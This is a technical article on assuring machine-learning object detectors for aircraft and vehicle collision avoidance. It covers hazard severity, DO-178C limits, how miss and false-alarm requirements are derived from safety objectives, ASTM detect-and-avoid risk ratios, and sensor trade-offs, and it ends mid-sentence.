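# Assuring Machine-Learning Object Detection for Collision Avoidance

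## The collision-avoidance pipeline and what assurance means

A collision-avoidance system detects objects near a vehicle's path, predicts collisions, and warns the operator or takes over the controls in time to prevent them. In aviation, detection has mostly relied on radio. Airliners carry transponders, which answer radio queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude, and equipment on each airliner uses the replies from nearby aircraft to assess the risk of collision. This method can't detect objects without transponders, such as many gliders and ultralights, pedestrians, and fallen trees. To detect those, a vehicle needs cameras, radar or laser scanners. The software that finds objects in the images is now usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer.

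Assurance means showing, to a regulator's satisfaction, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aviation has long done this well. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the present rate for jet transports at roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, almost a hundred times lower than in 1970. The engineering methods behind that record were developed for electronics and hand-written software, and they do not suit learned detection well. Even so, the pilots' association AOPA has reported that PilotEye, a learned traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, was going through certification with the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) at the same time. The rules are also unfinished. EASA has put proposed specifications for trustworthy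 AI out for comment, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward requirements for particular domains.

### One encounter, from image to climb command

Suppose two light aircraft are flying toward each other on a clear day, and one of them, the intruder, has no transponder. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, describes a camera system for this situation. In this example, the last step, choosing a manoeuvre, follows the rules of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners must carry. TCAS itself relies on transponder replies, so the example combines parts of two separate systems. However, the successor to TCAS, ACAS X, can also use tracks from cameras and radar.

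A camera in the nose takes a 12-megapixel picture. Ordinary software masks out any part of the aircraft's own structure, adjusts the colour channels to a fixed average and spread, and cuts the picture into about fifty tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The detector, a trained network, then processes each tile and outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a category such as fixed-wing or rotorcraft, and a confidence value between 0 and 1. It keeps no information from one picture to the next.

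A box in one picture may be a smudge on the lens. The tracker, which is also ordinary software, subtracts the aircraft's own motion and opens a tentative track for each new box. If later pictures contain matching boxes, the tracker confirms the track and passes it on. If a box is missing from a few pictures, the tracker extrapolates from the earlier ones, and after a long enough gap it deletes the track. Perhaps once a second, it outputs a list of objects with their relative position, size, time to collision and the uncertainty in each.

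Distance is the least reliable item in that list. A single camera measures direction well, but the network has to estimate distance from appearance. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, found the distance estimates noisier than the angle estimates, and smoothed the two separately to keep distance errors from affecting the angles.

Suppose the track shows the intruder 3,000 metres away and closing at 100 metres per second, which leaves 30 seconds. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS logic extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed and checks whether the time to closest approach and the miss distance both fall below set thresholds. If they do, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, in this case a climb. It then searches for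 the gentlest command in that direction that still achieves a required separation, 400 feet in their example.

Whether an avoidance command works depends heavily on the earlier stages of the pipeline. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute gains 25 feet every second. With 30 seconds' notice and a five-second reaction, it gains about 625 feet, ignoring the time it takes to reach that climb rate. If the detector misses the intruder for the first ten of those 30 seconds, the aircraft gains only 375 feet, and the same command is no longer enough.

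Kapoor and colleagues tested a complete chain of this kind on a drone, with cameras, a detector, a tracker and avoidance logic on board. The flight tests took about 80 hours, with closing speeds up to 144 km/h. The drone avoided traffic by manoeuvring horizontally, whereas TCAS relies on climbs and descents.

Ground vehicles go through the same steps. A car's emergency braking system draws boxes around the pedestrians and vehicles in each image, tracks them over time, estimates the time to impact and applies the brakes. A driverless train has to detect obstacles from much further away, because it stops slowly and cannot steer. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft that looks for "No Entry" signs. The network examines twelve successive images, a simple rule accepts the sign as real if enough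 of them contain a detection, and a controller alerts the crew or brakes. Being able to stop gives ground vehicles a great advantage over an aircraft in cruise, although Cima and colleagues caution that a standstill may not be the safest state on a motorway or a runway.

### Errors, hazards and how much they matter

A miss, or false negative, occurs when a detector fails to mark an object that is there. The miss probability is the chance of a miss in a single image. A detector can also mark something that is not there, which may lead to a false alarm, meaning a detection, track or warning with no hazard behind it. In one of Cima and colleagues' 12-megapixel pictures, a helicopter takes up a single pixel, which makes it easy to miss. In another, a network trained to find aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter, apparently because the training set included a helicopter model whose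 rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast.

Whether an error matters depends on how the rest of the vehicle responds to it, so safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. A hazard, which aviation calls a failure condition, is a state of the whole aircraft that can hurt the people on board, caused by one or more failures combined with the circumstances of the flight. Its severity is the worst credible outcome, rated on a scale from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. Cima and colleagues assign severities for two uses of their traffic detector. When the system only advises a pilot, a total loss of detection is minor if the crew knows about it, because they can go back to looking out of the window. If they don't know about it and another aircraft is on a collision course, the loss is hazardous. On a fully autonomous aircraft, an undetected loss in the same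 situation is catastrophic. Misleading traffic information is also catastrophic there, because a false alarm could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground.

Severity then sets two targets. The safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of the hazard, such as one in a thousand per flight hour for a minor hazard. The development assurance level, or DAL, sets how rigorous development must be, from A for the most critical functions down to E. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, illustrate the scale with a network that recognises airport signs. If the network only triggers a voice that reads signs to the pilot, level D is enough. If it can trigger the brakes when the pilot does not respond to a warning, it needs level C, and if it guides an autonomous aircraft, it needs B or A. The network is identical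 in all three cases, so a detector can only be called safe for a particular use.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the traffic detector, it includes daylight from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, weather good enough for visual flight, and a height of at least 300 feet above the ground. The detector's performance figures apply only within these conditions.

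The safety case combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes one for automated valet parking, built on argument templates like those of AMLAS, a framework for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. The part about the object detector rests on claims about the data, the network's design and training, and the tests. Each claim needs evidence, which is difficult to supply for learned components.

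### How engineers assure hardware and software

Hardware wears out and breaks at random. A manufacturer can run thousands of copies of a part, count the failures and state a mean time between them. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of part failures lead to the hazard, and calculate whether the hazard is rare enough to meet the safety objective. If it is not, they can fit a more reliable part or add a spare.

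Software errors are systematic. Software does not wear out, so its errors are in the design from the start, and the same conditions trigger them every time. One example is two processes writing to the same variable at the wrong moment. As Pai explains, the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They call for a rigorous process, in proportion to the DAL, on the theory that enough disciplined specification, review and testing will find the mistakes.

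The main guideline is DO-178C, which centers on tracing. Developers break each system requirement down into more detailed ones until every piece of code implements a requirement and every requirement has a test. Certification still depends on this link for every function, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. For example, the TCAS check must alert when the time to closest approach and the miss distance are both below their thresholds, and a programmer can write that as one "if" statement with two conditions. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the line of code and to its test.

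For the most critical software, the tests must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage. They must produce every outcome of each decision in the code, give each condition in a decision both of its values, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests do this for the TCAS check: one with both time and distance below their thresholds, one with only the time too long, and one with only the distance too large. Code that no requirement-based test reaches is suspect because it may do something the requirements don't call for.

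All of this assumes that someone can say what the software should do. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls such a statement an actionable specification. It requires a program that starts under certain conditions to finish in a state that meets a precise description. With one, engineers know what counts as wrong behaviour and can test for it.

### Why a trained network fits neither scheme

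Nobody has a specification of a pedestrian that an engineer could implement. Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves "person" undefined, and that word has to cover a child behind a pram, a worker crouching over a manhole and someone in a long coat at dusk. Similarly, Goodloe points out that an engineer may have gigabytes of pictures and still be unable to specify a hummingbird. The examples are the closest thing to a specification, or as Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm".

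Tracing then fails because a network's behaviour lies in its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and no single weight corresponds to "detect people in long coats". The code that runs the network is short and repetitive. It multiplies, adds and applies a simple function, layer after layer, and a handful of pictures will exercise nearly all of it. Researchers have proposed counting the neurons that a test set activates instead of the branches it executes, but Goodloe concludes that full coverage of that kind is easy to reach and not very meaningful. In the traffic cone example, every line of code behind the detection may have been correct, in which case a reviewer would have found no faulty statement to trace it to.

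Dmitriev and colleagues try to keep tracing possible by counting the training images among the requirements. They generated 500 pictures of airport signs in a flight simulator, added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos, sorted the test pictures into folders named after the requirement each one covers, and had colleagues review everything. They conclude that a network can meet all the DO-178C objectives for level D. The conclusion seems right, but it shows how little level D requires. A reviewer can confirm that a picture contains a sign and carries the right label, but can't tell from the pictures alone whether 500 of them from four simulated airports capture what signs look like at all the others. From level C upward, Dmitriev and colleagues find the objectives problematic, particularly those on structural coverage and low-level requirements, and the substitutes they list were still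 under evaluation.

If the software scheme fails, the obvious alternative is to treat the network like a hardware part and measure how often it goes wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects this, partly on the ground that machine-learning models behave non-deterministically. But a detector whose weights stay fixed after training is fully deterministic, as Pai points out. The same image always produces the same output, right or wrong, so a missed pedestrian is a systematic error, like a software bug.

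The randomness comes from the world. No one knows which images the camera will deliver next, only (at best) how often each kind turns up. Pai writes the failure probability of a network *f* as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The network supplies the ones and zeros, and the place of use supplies the weighting.

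A hypothetical detector misses 1 in 100 aircraft seen against the sky and 1 in 5 seen against forest. If forest is the background in 5% of images, it misses about 2% of aircraft overall. In a valley where forest is the background in half the images, it misses more than 10%, even though the network is unchanged and no part has broken. Hardware failure rates also shift with heat and vibration, but engineers know those influences and can measure them, whereas the list of image properties that affect detection is open-ended.

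Pai calls this kind of fault insufficient performance and puts it in the fault tree alongside random hardware failures, which Pai acknowledges departs from recommended practice. This seems justified for setting a requirement, but much less so for proving that a detector meets one, and Pai does not use it for that. Consecutive images from one camera are nearly alike, so a detector that misses an aircraft in one is likely to miss it in the next, and multiplying the miss probabilities as if they were independent gives a failure probability that is far too low. The 2026 paper also objects that counting failures does not uncover the design fault that causes them, and this objection holds despite the point about determinism, since a 2% miss rate, for example, does not show that forests are the problem.

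| | Random hardware failure | Software error | Insufficient performance of a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Wear, radiation, a faulty part | A mistake in the specification or code | Training that did not carry over to some inputs |
| Same input again | Usually works, until the part breaks | Fails again | Fails again |
| Usual evidence | Failure rates from many copies | Tracing, review, coverage tests | Error rates on sample data |
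| Main gap in that evidence | Causes that several parts share | Wrong or missing requirements | Samples that differ from the conditions of use |

One practical response is to keep the learned part small. Cima and colleagues confine the network to single images and leave tracking to classical software. The avoidance logic is also usually software of the kind that DO-178C covers. This limits machine learning to one component, but the detector's errors still affect the later stages. An engineer cannot choose how many detections should confirm a track, or how early to order a climb, without knowing how often the detector misses an object and whether it tends to do so in several consecutive images. Assurance therefore has to establish what each stage from the camera to the command must achieve for the whole system to be safe enough, and what evidence could show that it does.

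## Turning an acceptable collision risk into numerical requirements

A safety objective such as one hazard per thousand flight hours applies to a whole aircraft function. The people who train the detector need a more specific number, such as the share of images in which it is allowed to miss an object. According to *AI Safety* (2025), a paper from a European rotorcraft conference, EASA asks applicants in its guidance to link a model's performance metrics to the safety assessment. Pai found that the guidance does not explain how to make this link.

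The safety assessment of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft shows how an engineer might derive numerical requirements from an acceptable collision risk. The system checks twelve successive images for "No Entry" signs. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) carried out the original assessment in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai's revision covers only the alert to the crew, not automatic braking.

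### How much time the detector has

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.43 metres per second. The assessment allows the pilot three seconds to react to an alert, and assumes that the brakes then slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15.43 \times 3 + \frac{15.43^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 46.3 + 19.8 = 66.1 \text{ metres}$$

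The detector has to work from 85 metres away. That leaves 18.9 metres, which the aircraft crosses in 1.22 seconds, just enough time for twelve images at about ten per second.

The aircraft covers more than half of the 85 metres while the pilot reacts. If the system braked by itself, the aircraft would need only about 20 metres to stop, leaving the detector more than four seconds and some forty images. The stopping distance also depends heavily on braking. On a slippery taxiway where the aircraft slows by only 3 metres per second each second, stopping takes 86 metres including the pilot's reaction, so an alert at 85 metres comes too late however good the detector is. With good brakes, taxiing at 20 knots instead of 30 cuts this total to about 40 metres and gives the detector 4.4 seconds. A speed limit may therefore be a cheaper way to meet the objective than a better network.

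### Sharing out the objective

Dmitriev and colleagues rated loss or malfunction of the alert as a minor hazard, because the pilots are watching for signs themselves and the system only backs them up. The objective for a minor hazard is a probability of no more than 4 in 1,000 over an average four-hour flight.

A fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the hazard, their probabilities very nearly add up, so each part gets only a share of the total. Each part can be much less reliable if the hazard requires two independent failures at once, because their probabilities multiply. For example, if two independent detectors each fail to confirm 1.4% of signs, both will fail on the same sign only about 2 times in 10,000. The braking system has one camera and one detector, so their failure probabilities add. Pai considers this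 the weakest possible architecture and therefore a cautious starting point, since it gives the detector the smallest allowance.

In Pai's tree, a malfunctioning alert is either an alert when there is no sign ahead or no alert when there is a sign. The cause of a missing alert can be the cockpit warning system, the controller that decides when to alert, or the detector and its confirmation rule. The tree lists hardware failures separately and, following standard practice, leaves out logic errors in ordinary software.

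Pai also corrects the original tree, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing even when all the equipment is working. The correction matters a lot for learned detectors because they usually fail this way, and a self-test for failed equipment would not detect the problem.

Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues allowed the detector and its confirmation rule $4 \times 10^{-4}$ failures per flight, a tenth of the total. An average flight passes two signs, so they halved this to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per sign. Pai keeps that figure but states it per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign each time it taxis. The split between parts is partly a matter of judgement, and a different split would change all the numbers that follow but not the method.

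### From missed signs to missed images

Under the confirmation rule, the system accepts a sign as real once the detector finds it in at least $K$ of the last $M$ images, in any order. Here $M$ is 12 and Pai sets $K$ at 6, so the system fails to confirm a sign when the detector misses it in seven or more of the twelve images.

Suppose that the detector misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin, and the probability of failing to confirm the sign is

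$$\Pr(\text{not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the number of ways to pick $i$ images out of twelve, times the probability of missing the sign in exactly those images. The sum reaches the objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when the miss probability $p$ is about 0.124. Pai requires $p$ to be at most 0.1. At 0.1, the sum is $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a quarter of the objective.

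So a detector that misses one image in ten can support a function that misses one sign in 20,000. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the confirmation rule, provided the misses are independent.

Pai requires the miss rate measured in testing to be at most 0.1 and the true miss probability in use, which here equals the generalisation error, to be at most 0.124. The difference allows for measurement error, but keeping the error within that margin takes tens of thousands of independent test images.

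Another of Pai's requirements, which limits the share of misses in any twelve images to 0.187, looks less sound. This limit is the expected share plus one standard deviation, and three misses exceed it. A detector with a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would produce three or more misses in about 11% of sequences, even if its misses were independent, so it would regularly break this requirement while meeting the others. The figure could still be useful as a warning level for engineers.

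Pai reports that the original assessment, by Dmitriev and colleagues, used a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they arrive at a constant average rate. This gave a looser result, allowing a miss probability of up to 0.19 and requiring only 5 detections out of 12. A Poisson distribution works well for rare events with many opportunities to occur, but twelve images are few, and it gives some probability even to thirteen misses in twelve images. Pai finds the choice poorly justified and adds that Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledged that the binomial is more precise.

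With a miss probability of 0.19 and a rule of 5 out of 12, the binomial formula gives about 4 unconfirmed signs in 10,000. This is twice the objective of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, although it happens to match the allowance before halving. To meet the objective with this rule, the miss probability would have to be about 0.17 or lower.

### When misses come together

Consecutive images are nearly alike, so the misses are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in 2% of encounters the sign is hard to see, perhaps because the sun is low behind it, and the detector misses it in 60% of images. In the other 98%, it misses the sign in about 9% of images. The average miss probability is still 0.1, so the detector meets the requirement. But with a miss probability of 0.6, the chance of seven or more misses is 66.5%, and the overall share of unconfirmed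 signs is

$$0.02 \times 0.665 + 0.98 \times 0.000025 \approx 0.0133$$

About 1.3% of signs go unconfirmed, about 67 times the objective, and almost all of them come from the hard encounters. To meet the objective with the same average, fewer than about one in 4,400 encounters could be hard. In the extreme case, the detector either finds a sign in all twelve images or misses it in all of them. The confirmation rule then provides no benefit, and 10% of signs go unconfirmed, 500 times the objective.

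Pai replies that engineers can use the binomial model to set requirements but not to verify them. To verify them, engineers must test the detector and its confirmation rule on realistic sequences, with all their correlations, against every requirement. These include the top-level requirement that fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 go unconfirmed. The detector in the calculation above passes the single-image test but fails the top-level requirement.

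This defence works only if someone runs the top-level test. That test is much harder than measuring a miss rate on single images, because it has to show that an event is rare. A team short of test data will be tempted to measure the 0.1 and infer the rest from the formula, an inference that Pai rules out.

Pai also argues that requirements based on random behaviour are the minimum, because random behaviour lies between a detector that is always right and one that is always wrong. This is less convincing, since a real detector with the right average can still do worse than a random one, as the low-sun example shows. A safer requirement would apply the limit of 0.124 separately to each recognisable condition, such as low sun, rain or dirty signs. The detector in the example would then fail, provided that someone had thought to test low sun separately.

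### Working back from simulated collisions

The sign is a fairly easy case because it stands still and the system either confirms it in time or doesn't. When two aircraft converge, the detector becomes more likely to detect the intruder as it gets closer, and each manoeuvre changes the images the camera captures next, so no short formula connects the miss probability to the risk of collision.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, start from simulated encounters instead. They describe a perception system by a few performance characteristics, written $\eta$, and run a simulator of the whole aircraft to estimate how often each combination ends in failure. The acceptable set is every combination whose failure probability stays below a threshold $\gamma$:

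$$I = \{\eta \mid P_{\text{fail}}(\eta) < \gamma\}$$

In their aircraft example, a failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. One characteristic is the camera's horizontal field of view, from 30 to 100 degrees. The other two describe how detection gets worse with distance. At a range of $r$ metres, the probability of detection is

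$$P_{\text{detect}}(r) = y_0\left(1 - \frac{r}{x_0}\right) \quad \text{for } 200 < r < 1000$$

and zero at any other range. With $y_0 = 1$ and $x_0 = 2000$, for example, the system detects an intruder 85% of the time at 300 metres and 55% of the time at 900 metres.

Katz and colleagues based this line on two trained networks and drew it so that the networks always did at least as well as the line. In 200 simulated encounters, the simplified model led to more near mid-air collisions than the networks did, as intended, and preserved the trends in safety.

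The simplest way to find the acceptable set is to simulate every combination of values. Katz and colleagues did this to get a reference answer, using 21 values for each of the two detection characteristics and 8 for the field of view, or 3,528 combinations. They simulated 10,000 encounters for each combination, about 35 million in all, and then looked for a method that needs far fewer simulations.

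Their algorithm, which they call smoothing bandits, treats each combination as a slot machine with unknown odds. It simulates one encounter at a time. After $p$ safe outcomes and $q$ failures, a combination's failure probability follows a Beta$(1+q, 1+p)$ distribution. Every value is equally likely at first, and the distribution narrows as results come in.

Similar combinations tend to be about equally safe, so the algorithm uses results from one as evidence about the others. Ten safe simulated encounters with a 60-degree camera also count towards a 50-degree camera, but with less weight. The algorithm estimates from the data how quickly this weight should fall as combinations become less similar, and it falls faster where the risk changes quickly. Once there is a 95% probability that a combination's failure rate is below the threshold, the algorithm accepts it and stops simulating it. For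 the next encounter, it chooses a combination that looks likely to be safe or that has had few trials.

Katz and colleagues first tried this on a simpler problem, balancing a pendulum upright using a camera. The algorithm found most of the acceptable set after 500 simulated runs, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid. After 2,000 runs, it had wrongly accepted two combinations. On the aircraft problem, they ran each method five times, and smoothing bandits needed the fewest simulations while keeping at least 95% of the accepted combinations correct. A Gaussian process, a standard way to estimate an unknown function from a few samples, either left out many safe combinations or needed many more simulations.

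A designer can use the resulting set to weigh trade-offs, such as whether a longer detection range makes up for a camera's narrower field of view. Staying away from the edge of the set is wise, because up to one accepted combination in twenty may be unsafe.

The aircraft example used a threshold of 0.3, so a combination counted as acceptable even if almost 30% of encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. Without any sharing, eight safe encounters in a row are enough to show with 95% confidence that a combination meets this threshold, but a threshold of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ would require about 15,000 in a row for every combination. The efficiency that Katz and colleagues report may therefore not carry over to the rare failures that matter most in certification.

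The detection line also depends only on range, so it leaves out the hard backgrounds and bad light that make misses cluster. A simulator could include this effect by adding the strength of the correlation between misses as a fourth characteristic, but this would make the search larger. The results depend on how well the simulated encounters match real traffic.

### Risk ratios for small drones

The simulation method needs a threshold set outside the method itself. Choosing it is a pressing practical problem for drone operators in the United States, who need a waiver or exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight and must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to GAO's *FAA Planning Efforts Should Address How Drones Will Communicate* (2026).

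ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), known as F3442, gives numbers for drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots in low- and medium-risk airspace. It covers only the avoidance of crewed aircraft. The main measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\text{NMAC in an encounter, with the system})}{\Pr(\text{NMAC in an encounter, without it})}$$

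If the intruder broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio system based on GPS, the ratio must be at most 0.18. If the intruder is non-cooperative or has only a transponder, the limit is 0.30. ASTM also limits how often the drone comes within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of the intruder, a boundary called well clear. For this boundary, the maximum ratio is 0.40 for intruders with ADS-B and 0.50 for the others. These limits require the system to prevent some encounters from becoming dangerous, instead of relying on a last-second escape.

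The limit of 0.30 resembles the threshold in the simulation study but has a different meaning. It is the ratio of near mid-air collisions with the system to those without it. If 100 out of 1,000 encounters would end in a near mid-air collision without the system, a ratio of 0.30 allows 30 with it, which is 3% of encounters.

The risk ratio also puts a ceiling on missed intruders. If the system fails to detect a share $m$ of the intruders in time, those encounters keep their full risk. Suppose that for the intruders it does detect, avoidance still leaves 15% of the original risk. If the missed encounters are otherwise typical, the ratio is

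$$m + 0.15(1 - m) \le 0.30$$

so $m$ can be at most about 18%. Even with perfect avoidance it could not exceed 30%. ASTM sets no miss probability for single images. It leaves the company that assembles the system to work out what detection range, field of view and accuracy the ratios require, and a simulation search could help with that.

The risk ratio applies only once there is an encounter, so 18% is less lenient than it seems beside the 0.02% of signs that the taxiing system may leave unconfirmed. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) assumes at most one encounter every four days on average. At that rate, if one encounter in ten would otherwise end in a near mid-air collision, there would be one near mid-air collision every 40 days without the system and one about every 133 days with a risk ratio of 0.30. Anyone who uses the ratio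 as evidence of safety therefore also needs evidence about how much traffic the drone will meet.

Equipment failures have separate limits. In the 2023 edition, loss of function must occur less than once per 100 flight hours in a system for low-risk airspace and less than once per 1,000 in one for medium-risk airspace. Undetected faults that produce dangerously misleading information must be ten times rarer in each case. A learned detector that runs as built but overlooks an aircraft has not had an equipment failure, so its misses count toward the risk ratio.

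These thresholds may change. In July 2025, ASTM began a *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). The first task is to refine the risk ratios. One of the studies under review is ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration funded. Researchers at Mississippi State University used flight tests and data from 137 pilots to model how well pilots see other aircraft.

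When two crewed aircraft meet, either pilot may spot the other aircraft. A pilot usually can't see a small drone, so ASSURE argues that the drone should avoid collisions at least as well as both pilots together. If each pilot alone would prevent half of the near mid-air collisions, and they acted independently, together they would prevent three quarters. The drone alone would then need a ratio of 0.25. This seems fair, since the people in the crewed aircraft did not choose to share the airspace with something they can't see. But it ties the requirement to human eyesight, which is a fairly weak safeguard.

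### A budget for false alarms

Pai's requirements don't limit false positives, so a detector could meet all of them by reporting a "No Entry" sign in every image. Pai assumes that nothing else in view resembles the sign, leaves false positives for later work, and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The detector also has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a sign. The aircraft passes only a couple of signs per flight, but the detector examines images the whole time the aircraft is taxiing. At ten images per second, 15 minutes of taxiing produces 9,000 images, or 750 separate groups of twelve. The table shows what happens if the detector misses a real sign in 10% of images and wrongly reports one in 10% of images without a sign, again assuming independence.

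| Detections needed to confirm | Highest miss probability that meets the objective | Real signs left unconfirmed | False confirmations in 15 minutes of taxiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.17 | 3 in a million | 3.2 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.12 | 50 in a million | 0.4 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.08 | 540 in a million | 0.04 |

With a rule of 6 out of 12, the crew would get a false alert on roughly every second or third taxi. Requiring a seventh detection makes false alerts about ten times rarer, but the system then no longer meets its objective for real signs. To keep the 6 out of 12 rule and get fewer than one false alert per thousand taxis, the detector must report nonexistent signs in at most about 3.4% of images. Like misses, false detections cluster. The detector will mistake an advertisement that looks like a "No Entry" sign for a real one in image after image, and no confirmation rule of this kind will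 filter it out.

Because of this trade-off, designers can meet a limit on misses alone by allowing more false alarms. A false alarm can be dangerous if it makes a vehicle brake or turn unnecessarily. A crew that has heard twenty false alerts is also less likely to act on the next one, and the three seconds allowed for reaction time in the distance budget are then no longer valid.

ASTM's risk ratio accounts for only some effects of false alarms. It includes a false alarm that causes a manoeuvre leading to a loss of well clear or a near miss, but excludes pilots who ignore alarms or switch the system off. Alerts about real aircraft can also be unnecessary. A system that alerts earlier gives the pilot more time, but it also warns about many aircraft that would have passed safely, and ASTM cautions that operators may find this unacceptable.

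The 2023 edition therefore adds a separate guideline that false alarms should make up less than 10% of all tracks the system encounters. ASTM describes the figure as engineering judgement and a rule of thumb, and it is a weak limit. If tracks of birds and cars count toward the total, a drone that tracks a thousand of them in a day could raise almost a hundred false alarms and still comply. A limit per flight hour, based on how many false alarms a crew will tolerate before it stops responding, would give the detector's designers a firmer limit.

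## Sensor input, scene preparation and the declared operating conditions

The limits on misses and false alarms apply to the detector, but whether it meets them depends partly on the data it receives. A sensor may record an object too faintly, or the software that prepares the data may make the object harder to recognise. Both problems depend on the conditions of use, which engineers have to write down before they can collect suitable training and test data.

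### What each sensor measures

A camera measures direction much better than distance. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (2026) explains that errors in the intruder's estimated position therefore lie along the line of sight. Because the tracker calculates velocity from successive positions, most of the velocity error lies along that line too. The system can therefore establish the plane in which the intruder is moving, but not how soon it will arrive.

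Radar and lidar measure distance directly by sending out a signal and timing the echo. Radar uses radio waves and also measures closing speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. Lidar uses laser light, which it can aim much more finely, and produces a cloud of points that traces the shape of nearby objects. An infrared camera measures direction like an ordinary camera, but it records heat instead of visible light, so it also works at night.

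| Sensor | Measures directly | Useful range | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Bearing, outline, colour | 1 to 2 km for a light aircraft with a wide lens | Darkness, glare, fog, heavy rain, low contrast |
| Infrared camera | Bearing, outline, heat | Depends on pixel count, as for a camera | Fog, heavy rain, objects as warm as their background |
| Radar | Distance, closing speed, rough bearing | Longest of the four | Weak reflectors such as pedestrians, wires and small drones |
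| Lidar | Distance, bearing, shape | Long for a road vehicle, much shorter in fog | Fog, smoke, snow, heavy rain |

Fog weakens a lidar echo twice, because the light crosses the fog on the way out and again on the way back. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models the returning power at range $R$ as proportional to $e^{-2\alpha R}$, where $\alpha$ depends on the density of the fog. It defines visibility as the distance at which fog has removed 95% of an object's contrast. If fog dims laser light as much as visible light, an echo from that distance keeps only 5% of 5%, or one four-hundredth, of its clear-air strength. In the dataset's densest fog, that distance is 50 metres. The droplets also reflect light, and when their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in the fog, closer than the object.

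Smoke has similar effects. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026), a lidar-based position estimate diverged or stopped updating in dense smoke, and the system had to switch to radar. Fog and rain barely affect radar, according to the measurements that *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites.

Lidar seems to remain useful in bad weather as long as some of its light gets through. *RAF* (2026) reports that adding lidar to a detector that used a camera and radar raised its average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both misses and false detections, from 41.5 to 66.4 in adverse weather. But *RADE-Net* (2026), a radar-only detector for road vehicles, did better than lidar-based detectors in almost every category of bad weather, and worse in normal weather. In the RADE-Net results, detectors using radar also scored better in bad weather than in good. Fog can't improve a radar,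 so the bad-weather scenes were probably easier in some other way, such as having less traffic. Scores from different weather conditions are comparable only to the extent that the scenes are otherwise similar.

Radar has another advantage for assurance. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that engineers can model every step of radar detection from known physics. They can't do this for a camera because light, weather and background vary too much, so they have to train a network and measure its performance statistically. Radar also tends to degrade gradually, whereas visual systems can fail abruptly, according to Military Aerospace's *Technologies that separate crewed and uncrewed aircraft*. But radar can't replace cameras entirely. RADE-Net performed poorly on pedestrians and bicycles, partly because they reflect little radio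 energy, and wires and small drones are often easier to detect in an image. Many vehicles therefore carry several kinds of sensor.

### How many pixels an aircraft covers

The traffic detector that Cima and colleagues describe has to cover 66 degrees vertically and 220 degrees horizontally. Its camera produces images of 4290 by 2800 pixels. Suppose that one such camera, with an ordinary lens, covers the full 66 degrees of height. The focal length in pixels is then

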